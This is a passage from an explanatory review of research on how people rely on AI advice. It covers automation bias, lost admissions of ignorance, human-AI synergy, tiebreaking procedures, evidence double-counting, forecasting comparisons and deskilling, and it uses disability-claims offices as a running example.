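Participants with the chatbot also reported more confidence, at 77 out of 100 on average, against 65 for those without it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. A supervisor who asks her staff how sure they are, and checks only the doubtful cases, would therefore learn less from their replies about where the errors are.

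The puzzles are artificial, and each has one answer that a careful person can work out. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw called the experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

### When "I don't know" disappears

Part of judging is deciding whether the evidence supports any conclusion. A disability officer who can't tell from the file whether a claimant is able to work may order another medical examination, which is often better than guessing. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice changes this decision. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*.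 Participants could always decline to answer.

In each experiment, only some participants had access to AI advice. In the last three, Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and changed nothing when a participant declined to answer.

| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
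|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (314 people) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second (310) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third (812), no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, with payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth (843), no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, with payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (853), no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, with payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants had to ask for the advice in the first four experiments. In the fifth, it appeared automatically, as it does above many search results, and the outcome was much the same.

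The third experiment also measured confidence. Without AI or payment, participants answered 28% of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100, so on average their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, they answered 10% correctly and rated their confidence at 76.

Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. They gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 for each wrong one, so they could expect to earn money by answering only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Among participants with access to AI, those who were paid asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six rather than 5.3 in the fourth experiment) and gave more correct answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the fourth experiment, the average paid participant lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and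 about 3 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues designed the questions so that the AI would nearly always be wrong. They asked about details that online text rarely describes and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost every question wrong. Three stronger models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. The fall in accuracy therefore does not measure how often AI misleads people in general.

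The design rules out the possibility that participants stopped saying "I don't know" because the AI had taught them the right answers. That could happen with an AI that is usually right, but these participants had learned almost nothing true. Participants with AI also gave fewer correct answers than those without it, even though they answered more questions, so some must have abandoned answers they would have got right on their own.

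The result could reflect sensible delegation to a tool that seemed reliable, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't because the advice was wrong. Nobody told the participants that this AI was bad at these questions, and people who are used to correct answers from AI can sensibly rely on the next one, even if it turns out to be wrong. The coding of the answers also makes the result harder to interpret. The study counted blank responses and random typing as suspended judgment, so part of the fall in suspended judgment may come from bored participants who copied the AI's answer instead of typing nonsense. No one has tested whether people stop admitting ignorance to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

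Losing "I don't know" would matter for collective knowledge even if every participant behaved reasonably. When people admit they don't know something, others learn that the question is still open. In the unpaid part of the fourth experiment, AI access reduced these admissions from 32% of responses to 2% and raised the share of wrong answers from 40% to 87%. A researcher could see from the answers given without AI that the group knew little about these films, but if she had only the answers given with AI, the group would seem to know a great deal and she would have less reason to look anything up.

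### Experts with AI advice

Studies using film trivia and puzzles are weak evidence about people who judge for a living. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues recruited 28 specialists, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years' experience. The specialists estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Two weeks later, the specialists judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

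The AI's estimates were very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. They still reduced the specialists' typical error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias by counting an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, since one kind of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells. Specialists made 560 estimates with AI and moved 67 of them across that threshold to the AI's side. In 29 of these cases, the AI was right and the specialist's first estimate was wrong. In the other 38, the specialist replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Those 38 cases are 7% of all the estimates made with AI, within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found in other medical specialties.

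The 7% could understate or overstate the AI's influence. It is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If a fifth of the estimates had combined a correct specialist with a wrong AI, the specialists would have given in to the AI in about a third of those cases. But no group judged the images a second time without AI. People who estimate the same percentage twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers, so some of the 38 would probably have changed from right to wrong anyway.

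A statistical model of the specialists' final estimates gave their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. A specialist whose first estimate was 20%, and who then saw an AI estimate of 40%, would end up at roughly 29%. The specialists were therefore combining two opinions rather than deferring to the AI. Moving about halfway towards an advisor's answer is close to the best policy if the advisor is competent and independent. But the specialists also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far.

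*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) isolated the effect of knowing that advice came from an AI. In the experiment, 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade by counting. The proposed grade was three points too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct, and three points too lenient in another, where only one was. Some teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had, with everything else identical.

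When the proposed grade was too harsh, the gap between teachers' final grades and the fair grade averaged 1.58 points if they thought the proposal came from an AI and 1.38 points if they thought it came from a colleague. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, though the estimate is imprecise.

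A wrong grade therefore influenced the teachers whoever had proposed it, and the AI label made this somewhat worse in one direction. When asked afterwards how willing they were to let AI grade, the teachers answered −1 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. Their general distrust of AI evidently did not lead them to correct its harsh grades fully.

The label's effect is much better established than the reason for it. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent, but teachers rated an AI grader's ability below a colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers also rated ability only after they had graded, so their ratings may partly be justifications for how they graded.

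Other experiments have found that people give more weight to advice from AI than to advice from humans. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, had students estimate how much of a fake news article a human had written, and they relied more on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from other students. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, offered people two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Human advisors with a financial incentive also swayed people, but less than the chatbot did.

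### Could a perfect reasoner have done better?

Most of these studies describe their participants as biased or too reliant on AI. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many such experiments can't support this conclusion because they don't give participants enough information to work out the right choice.

Their standard comes from decision theory. A person faces an uncertain state of the world, receives a signal about it, such as an AI's prediction, and picks an action. A scoring rule assigns a score to each action in each state. An ideal reasoner starts with the probability of each state, updates it on the signal using Bayes' rule, and picks the action with the highest expected score. A decision is flawed if its expected score is lower than that action's. A bad outcome alone doesn't make a decision flawed,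 so someone who takes an umbrella when rain is likely has made no mistake if the day stays dry. To call participants biased, researchers must therefore tell them how their answers will be scored, and enough about how the AI's advice relates to the truth to work out the best action.

One of their examples concerns an AI that predicts whether flights will be delayed, and a small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the AI correctly labels 80% of the late flights and 80% of the punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a flight with the label "delayed" has an 80% chance of being late. If only a tenth are late, the chance is

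(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

A participant who knows only that the AI is "80% accurate" can't tell which of these situations she is in. If she books the flight anyway and it leaves late, the researchers may record that she wrongly rejected good advice, even though she may have made the best choice available.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their framework applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and three of those did so only in some conditions. Another four reported too little detail to tell.

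Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that AI made people more or less accurate. They argue only that it can't show people used the AI badly unless the problem was well defined. The fall in correct answers about films is therefore still a valid finding, but the claim that participants should have known better is unsupported.

Some of the newer experiments provide stronger evidence than others. The film study is the weakest, because participants could neither work out the answers nor know how reliable the AI was. Rosbach and colleagues asked specialists for percentages and then scored them as right or wrong with a cut-off at 25%, so a specialist who moved from 24% to 26% could count as a case of automation bias although her estimate had hardly changed. Shaw and Nave's puzzles contain everything needed to solve them, but in their first two experiments participants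 earned no bonus for correct answers, so someone who valued her time more than her score could reasonably copy the AI's answer. The grading and investment experiments provide the strongest evidence. Teachers could check the AI's advice by counting to four, so they didn't need to estimate its reliability, and investors who wanted a higher return had no reason to choose a fund that was strictly worse. People followed bad advice in these experiments too, so a lack of information can't fully explain why they do it.

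A practical reply to the objection is that officers who use an AI advisor at work rarely know its error rate on the kind of claim in front of them, so experiments that leave people uninformed may resemble real offices fairly well. If the officer follows wrong advice, the claimant gets the wrong ruling whether or not the officer was at fault. But the remedy depends on why the officer defers. An officer who reasonably believes the AI is accurate needs to know where it fails, and one who finds checking tedious needs more time or a stronger reason to check.

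### What makes people rely on AI more or less

Feedback and money together had the largest effect in these experiments. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. Among people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong, the share who rejected its answer rose from 20% to 42%. Participants were also more likely to follow the chatbot when it was right, so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious.

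Faulty advice still lowered participants' scores. Without the incentives, they solved 42% of puzzles alone and 31% when the chatbot was set to be wrong. With the incentives, they solved 64% alone and 46% with the faulty chatbot. Both scores rose, but the gap between them did not shrink and may have grown. However, the figures for people working alone come from only one puzzle each.

Because participants got the money and the feedback together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without feedback and saw a weaker response, which suggests that feedback accounts for much of the effect, though the tasks were very different. That would be discouraging for a disability office, where feedback comes late and only through appeals. It may be easier to make people answerable for their accuracy, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found reduced errors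 of commission in their simulator.

Time pressure clearly makes judgment worse, but the evidence that it makes people rely more on AI is modest. In the pathology experiment, the ten-second limit raised the weight on the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. Specialists dropped correct answers for wrong ones 19 times with the limit and 19 times without it. Their errors in those cases averaged 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it, but with so few cases and such variable errors, that difference could easily be chance. Shaw and Nave limited some participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants solved fewer puzzles, with or without the chatbot's help, but did not consult it more often.

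Experience offers some protection against over-reliance on AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate completely). Specialists with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five, other things being equal. But experienced specialists may also ignore good advice.

In the grading experiment, the AI label clearly affected teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, and had little or no effect on the others. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that keen users of technology are better at overseeing AI. Shaw and Nave found that participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or enjoyed effortful thinking lost less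 accuracy when it was wrong.

Warnings are easy to give and seem to help somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI gave biased advice on a classification task, and people who read a warning that AI can err adopted less of its bias. Afterwards, 93% of the warned group said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice tended to rate the AI as more helpful, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people are checking its advice.

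A more demanding remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This guarantees that a judgment exists, and it also produces useful information. Suppose an officer is right on 60% of yes-or-no claims, an AI is right on 80%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of claims,

and when they agree they will be right 86% of the time (0.48 ÷ 0.56). On the other 44% they disagree, and the AI is right in only 73% of those cases. The office then knows which claims need a second look. If the officer sees the AI's answer first and adopts it, that signal is lost, as it was when every voter copied the same advisor.

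Experiments suggest that having people decide before they see an AI's advice can make them rely on it less, but the evidence that this improves their judgment is weaker. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several designs that push people to think before accepting advice, including one that asked for their own decision first. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the AI's explanation did, but people liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so they relied more on their own judgment but were no better at telling good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

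## Is a person with AI advice more accurate than the AI alone?

Suppose disability officers are right on 60% of claims by themselves, an AI is right on 80%, and officers who see the AI's advice are right on 72%. The advice helps the officers, but the office would make fewer mistakes if the AI decided claims alone. A manager who only compares the officers' accuracy before and after the software arrives will see the 12-point gain but not the 8-point gap that remains between the advised officers and the AI.

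Human-AI synergy means that a person and an AI together perform better than either does alone. Without synergy, an office would be at least as accurate using only the better of the two, and it would save the cost of the other. It might still want a person involved for other reasons, such as having someone who can answer for the decision.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, in papers that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Some scored accuracy and others scored error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result into Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

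g = J × (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s.

M₁ is the average score of the human-AI combination, M₂ is the average score of what it is compared with, s is the pooled standard deviation of the scores, and J is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of about 5 points. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

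| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Against the better party, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Against the better party, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Against the better party, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
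| Against the better party, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI therefore helped people a good deal. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. But on average, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. It did clearly worse on decision tasks, in which people choose among fixed options. It may have done better on creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, but with only 34 comparisons the interval includes zero.

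The last two rows matter most for the choice between support and replacement. One experiment in the collection used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People alone spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly and reached 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it every time. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, well above what either achieved alone.

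These results differ because of how people settled their disagreements with the AI. A person adds accuracy only if they settle disagreements correctly more often than they would by always siding with whichever of the two is more accurate alone. The rough estimates here treat each task as a choice between two answers and assume that the person's errors and the AI's are independent. On the hotel reviews, the two would both be right in 0.55 × 0.73 = 40% of cases and would disagree in 48%. Always siding with the AI would settle 69% of those disagreements correctly, but the participants' overall score implies that they settled only about 60% correctly. On the birds, always siding with the person would settle 61% correctly, and the participants settled about 86% correctly.

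Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. Another possible explanation is that people mostly trust themselves, which does little harm when they are more accurate than the AI. That habit could explain why they lose less accuracy in those cases, but it can't explain scores higher than either the person or the AI achieves alone, so people must also have some skill at telling good advice from bad.

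When the AI alone outperformed people alone, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations and fell short of the AI by 0.54. Very roughly, advice closed a little more than half the gap between people's performance and the AI's.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared each one with either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever had scored higher in that experiment. When the two are about equally good, luck decides which scores higher, and the higher score overstates how good that one is. An office also has to choose which to use before it knows the scores. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together, because organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work.

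The results also varied widely, and sampling error explained almost none of the variation. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the evidence is mostly about AI advisors rather than other forms of support. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. The collection also leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where support might be most valuable.

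AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023 and now outperforms people at many tasks where it used to do worse. If the pattern in the last two rows still holds, the average loss from adding a person to a decision has probably grown.

### Would feedback change the result?

Researchers have put much effort into AI systems that explain their answers or state how confident they are, hoping that people will then know when to trust them. Neither feature made a significant difference on average in the meta-analysis. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. A person who never finds out whether the AI's last answer was right has little basis for deciding whether to trust the next one, however well the AI explains it.

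They reexamined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants learned the correct answer after judging a case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten papers gave feedback in any condition, and these supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons.

Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. In those cases, synergy was clearly negative without feedback (g = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). It tended to be positive with feedback (g = 0.30), but that estimate comes from 24 comparisons and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference.

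This is plausible, because an explanation gives people something to learn from. Suppose an AI often recommends denying a claim because the claimant missed several appointments. An officer who reads this reason fifty times without seeing an outcome may come to find it persuasive. If she learns that most of those claimants were too ill to travel, she can start overruling the AI when it gives that reason and keep following its advice in other cases.

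None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the link between feedback and synergy is only a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways. One paper, in which people judged beer and book reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test, supplied more than a third of the comparisons with feedback. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers on that paper had picked reviews on which the AI was about as accurate as people. That choice alone makes synergy easier to achieve, so the synergy attributed to feedback may be due to the choice of reviews.

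The reanalysis partly answers this worry. It adjusted for the factors in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the feedback effect stayed the same in all twelve models. Ten papers are too few to adjust for every factor at once. Three studies with data on individual cases provide more direct evidence. Participants gradually moved towards an AI that was better than they were, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

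An experiment that gave feedback to a random half of its participants would settle much of this, and it would not be hard to run. A disability office could mix old claims that a panel of senior judges has already decided into officers' caseloads, and tell a random half of the officers the panel's answer after each one.

### Keeping the two judgments apart

An AI advisor gives a person two jobs: judging the case, and judging the advice. In the hybrid confirmation tree, which Berger and colleagues test in *Beyond AI advice*, people have only the first job. The procedure has four steps:

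1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case separately.
3. If the two agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer is final.

This amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, in which the office asks for the second person's vote only when it could change the result. Let p be the accuracy of each person and a the accuracy of the AI. If all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is

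p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p.

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the second term, the first person is right, the AI is wrong, and the second person sides with the first. In the third, the first person is wrong and the second sides with the AI. With people who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, the sum is

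0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826.

About 83% of the answers are right, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78% for a majority vote of three such people. The second person judges 38% of the cases, so each case takes an average of 1.38 human judgments, while a vote among people needs at least two.

A very accurate AI is still better off alone. Subtracting a from the formula leaves

p² × (1 − a) − (1 − p)² × a,

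which is the share of cases in which both people rightly overrule the AI, minus the share in which both wrongly overrule it. The result is positive only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. For people who are right 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3, and the procedure beats the AI until the AI's accuracy reaches about 84%. For people who are right 90% of the time, that point is close to 99%. Berger (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, shows that the advantage over both parties is greatest when people and AI are similarly accurate and their decisions do not overlap too much.

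Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary advice using ten existing datasets, which held more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with those of every possible pair of people who had judged it without advice. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (interval 3.73 to 5.27). The results were calculated from existing answers, so they don't show how staff would behave if they knew a colleague might settle the case.

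The gain comes from the disagreements, which made up about a third of cases.

| When person and AI disagreed | Person with AI advice | Second person as tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | Adopted its answer in 34% of cases | Chose its answer in 71% |
| AI was wrong | Kept the right answer in 80% | Chose the right answer in 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the procedure was more accurate than they were overall. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people with no AI. A claimant with a kind of illness the AI misjudges would therefore be more likely to get an accurate decision from an office that doesn't use it.

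The 34% figure reflects less reliance on AI than the experiments in which people followed a faulty chatbot four times in five. One likely reason is that in half of the datasets, the same people had already judged each case alone before they saw the advice, which tends to make people rely on it less. The participants who consulted the chatbot had often not settled on an answer first. Over-reliance and under-reliance can also occur together, since even the participants behind the 34% figure gave up a correct answer in a fifth of the cases where the AI contradicted it.

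The tiebreakers were 71% accurate when the AI was right and 47% accurate when it was wrong, because many cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for people. If their errors were independent of the AI's, as the formula assumes, the two figures would be equal. The formula therefore overstates what a real office would gain.

A second person who breaks a tie also has to be good at the task. In another study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time, so asking a second person to break a tie was close to tossing a coin. In three versions of that study, asking a second person did worse than giving people an AI that either stated and explained its answer or reported its accuracy. Following the AI more often would have helped more than any second opinion.

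The results look much better with a strong tiebreaker. The procedure beat AI advice by 17 points when the first judge was among the weakest third and the second among the strongest, but it did slightly worse than advice when the second judge was among the weakest third. Senior staff are therefore more useful as tiebreakers than as first judges, and they would see only the disputed cases. The extra work would still be considerable, because the second person had to judge between a fifth and a half of the cases, depending on the dataset. If a third of the 2.2 million disability claims that Americans file each year needed a second judge, that would add more than 700,000 judgments.

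### Counting the same evidence twice

A vote leaves out how confident each party is. A radiologist who is 55% confident should usually defer to an AI that is 95% confident, and a good radiologist with AI advice could do this without a tiebreaker. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested whether professional radiologists combine evidence this way. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information the AI lacked, such as a patient's history.

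The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but the AI's predictions made no difference on average. Yet the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of the radiologists, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, which reports a discussion with Alex Moehring. The radiologists did change their assessments in response to the AI's predictions, but they gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as separate evidence, even though the AI had looked at the same image they had.

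A small example shows how double-counting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia. A shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four, and the patient's history, which the AI never sees, divides them by six. The odds are then

4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67 to 1,

or a 40% chance, and she correctly leans against pneumonia. Now the AI reads the same shadow and reports an 80% chance, which is odds of 4 to 1. She has already taken the shadow into account, so this should change nothing. If she treats it as new evidence, the odds become 4 × 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7 to 1, or 73%, and she diagnoses pneumonia. Giving the AI less weight helps, but even if she lets it only double the odds, she ends up at 57%. Her own contribution was the history, and the repeated evidence has drowned it out.

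Underweighting the AI's advice does harm in different cases, when the AI has detected something the doctor missed. The two mistakes may cancel out for one patient, but both do harm across a whole clinic. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on AI recommendations and compares it with the radiology data. It also finds that people in both settings put weight on their own first assessment, although the AI was often more accurate.

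Theoretical work shows that double-counting can make good advice harmful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) identifies conditions in which showing people an informative AI signal worsens their decisions, because they misjudge how far it overlaps with what they already know. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), the outcome depends on the AI's capability and how much its evidence overlaps with the person's. In some cases the person and the AI together do better than either alone, in others the advice does harm, and in the rest the AI should decide alone. The models don't establish how common each case is, but the radiologists made the kind of mistake the models assume.

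The best AI for replacing a person may therefore be a poor one for advising her. An office that wants to replace its officers should buy the most accurate system it can find, but if it wants to advise them, it might do better with a slightly less accurate system that draws on evidence they don't have. Moehring makes this point in the Wharton discussion, and it is a problem for developers who choose models by benchmark scores.

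Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) support a similar conclusion with an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. People gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own evidence, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. Under the best policy, the AI decided the cases on which it was confident, and people decided the rest after seeing its prediction. Showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases.

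To see why dividing cases can work so well, take an AI that is right on 95% of the 60% of claims it finds easy, and on 60% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 81%. Officers are right on 75% of both kinds. If the AI rules on the easy claims and the officers on the rest, the accuracy is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 87%.

The AI replaces human judgment on some claims and leaves the rest to the officers. This division is more accurate than either the AI or the officers alone, even though no officer receives advice.

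The scheme requires an AI whose confidence matches its accuracy. If the AI is confident about claims it judges poorly, it will keep the ones that an officer should see. The scheme also leaves 3% of all claims with a wrong ruling that no person has reviewed. With 2.2 million claims a year, that would be 66,000 mistakes, and the office could learn about them only from appeals or by checking a random sample.

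Gérard Cachon, an operations researcher at Wharton, points out in the same discussion that checking also becomes less rewarding as the AI improves, so an employer has to pay more for careful inspection. If each claim takes twenty minutes to check and the AI is wrong on one in ten, a perfect inspector finds a mistake about every three hours. If the AI is wrong on one in a hundred, she finds one about every 33 hours, which is most of a working week.

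### When the AI matches the experts

Forecasting is a good test of whether people still add accuracy, because the outcomes eventually become known and neither people nor AI can see them in advance. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots. Both teams give probabilities for the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

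The score for each question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question, roughly the difference between giving the true outcome a 70% chance and giving it 57%. Their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points that summer, which is like the difference between 70% and 69.8% and could easily be chance (p = 0.935).

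Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to the bot team did not improve its score. A team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points because most of the bots were much worse than the top ten.

Other comparisons are less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) uses a separate benchmark to compare AI models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. The comparison is indirect because the benchmark's human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the result. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that an AI that follows market prices will overreact to prominent news whenever the market does. The company also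 says it has not found language models equal to its forecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It cites Metaculus as showing professionals ahead "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but does not describe the 2026 results.

The professionals are still useful even though the bots are equally accurate. In spring 2026 the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but the average scores were close because the bots often won by larger margins. The two teams evidently made different mistakes, so an average of their forecasts might be more accurate than either team's.

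How much a person can add depends on accuracy and on overlap. Let the person's typical error be s_H, the AI's be s_A, and the correlation between their errors be r. If neither is biased, the best weighted average of their estimates gives the person a positive weight only when

r < s_A ÷ s_H.

When the person and the AI are equally accurate, combining their estimates improves accuracy unless their errors are identical. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a simple average reduces the mean squared error by a quarter. If the AI's typical error falls to half the person's, her estimate helps only if the correlation is below 0.5. Even at a correlation of 0.2, her estimate should get a weight of only 14%, which reduces the AI's typical error from 10 points to about 9.6.

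By this calculation, a person adds less accuracy as the AI improves, but she can keep adding some for much longer if she has information the AI lacks. A disability officer who interviews claimants may notice that one of them can't sit through a half-hour conversation, which is useful to know even if the AI reads medical files better than she does. If the office ends the interviews to save money, she will have only the same file as the AI and will probably add little accuracy.

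## What happens to people's skill when the AI is taken away

People can check an AI's work only if they have enough skill to notice when it is wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that trainees who learn only with AI may never acquire that skill. If staff in a disability office lost it, the AI could in effect decide the claims, even if the official procedure stayed the same.

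Suppose an AI rules on claims and gets 10 of every 100 wrong, and an officer reviews every ruling. If she can tell a right ruling from a wrong one 80% of the time, she objects to 8 of the 10 wrong rulings and 18 of the 90 right ones, so about 31% of her objections are sound. If her skill falls to 60%, she objects to 6 wrong rulings and 36 right ones, and only 14% of her objections are sound. At 50%, her objections are no more accurate than if she picked rulings at random. Even at 60%, a manager would see six out of seven objections fail and would have good reason to discourage them. If officers then stop objecting, the AI decides the claims, although nobody chose to let it.

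*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already had, from "never-skilling", in which a learner doesn't develop the ability because AI does the work that would have taught it. Either could leave the officer unable to check the AI's output, and Bainbridge's argument about control rooms predicts deskilling. To detect either one, researchers have to test people without the AI after they have worked with it, which most experiments on AI advice don't do. The best-known evidence on deskilling comes from doctors, and most of the evidence on never-skilling comes from students.

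### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. It is a standard measure of skill because higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

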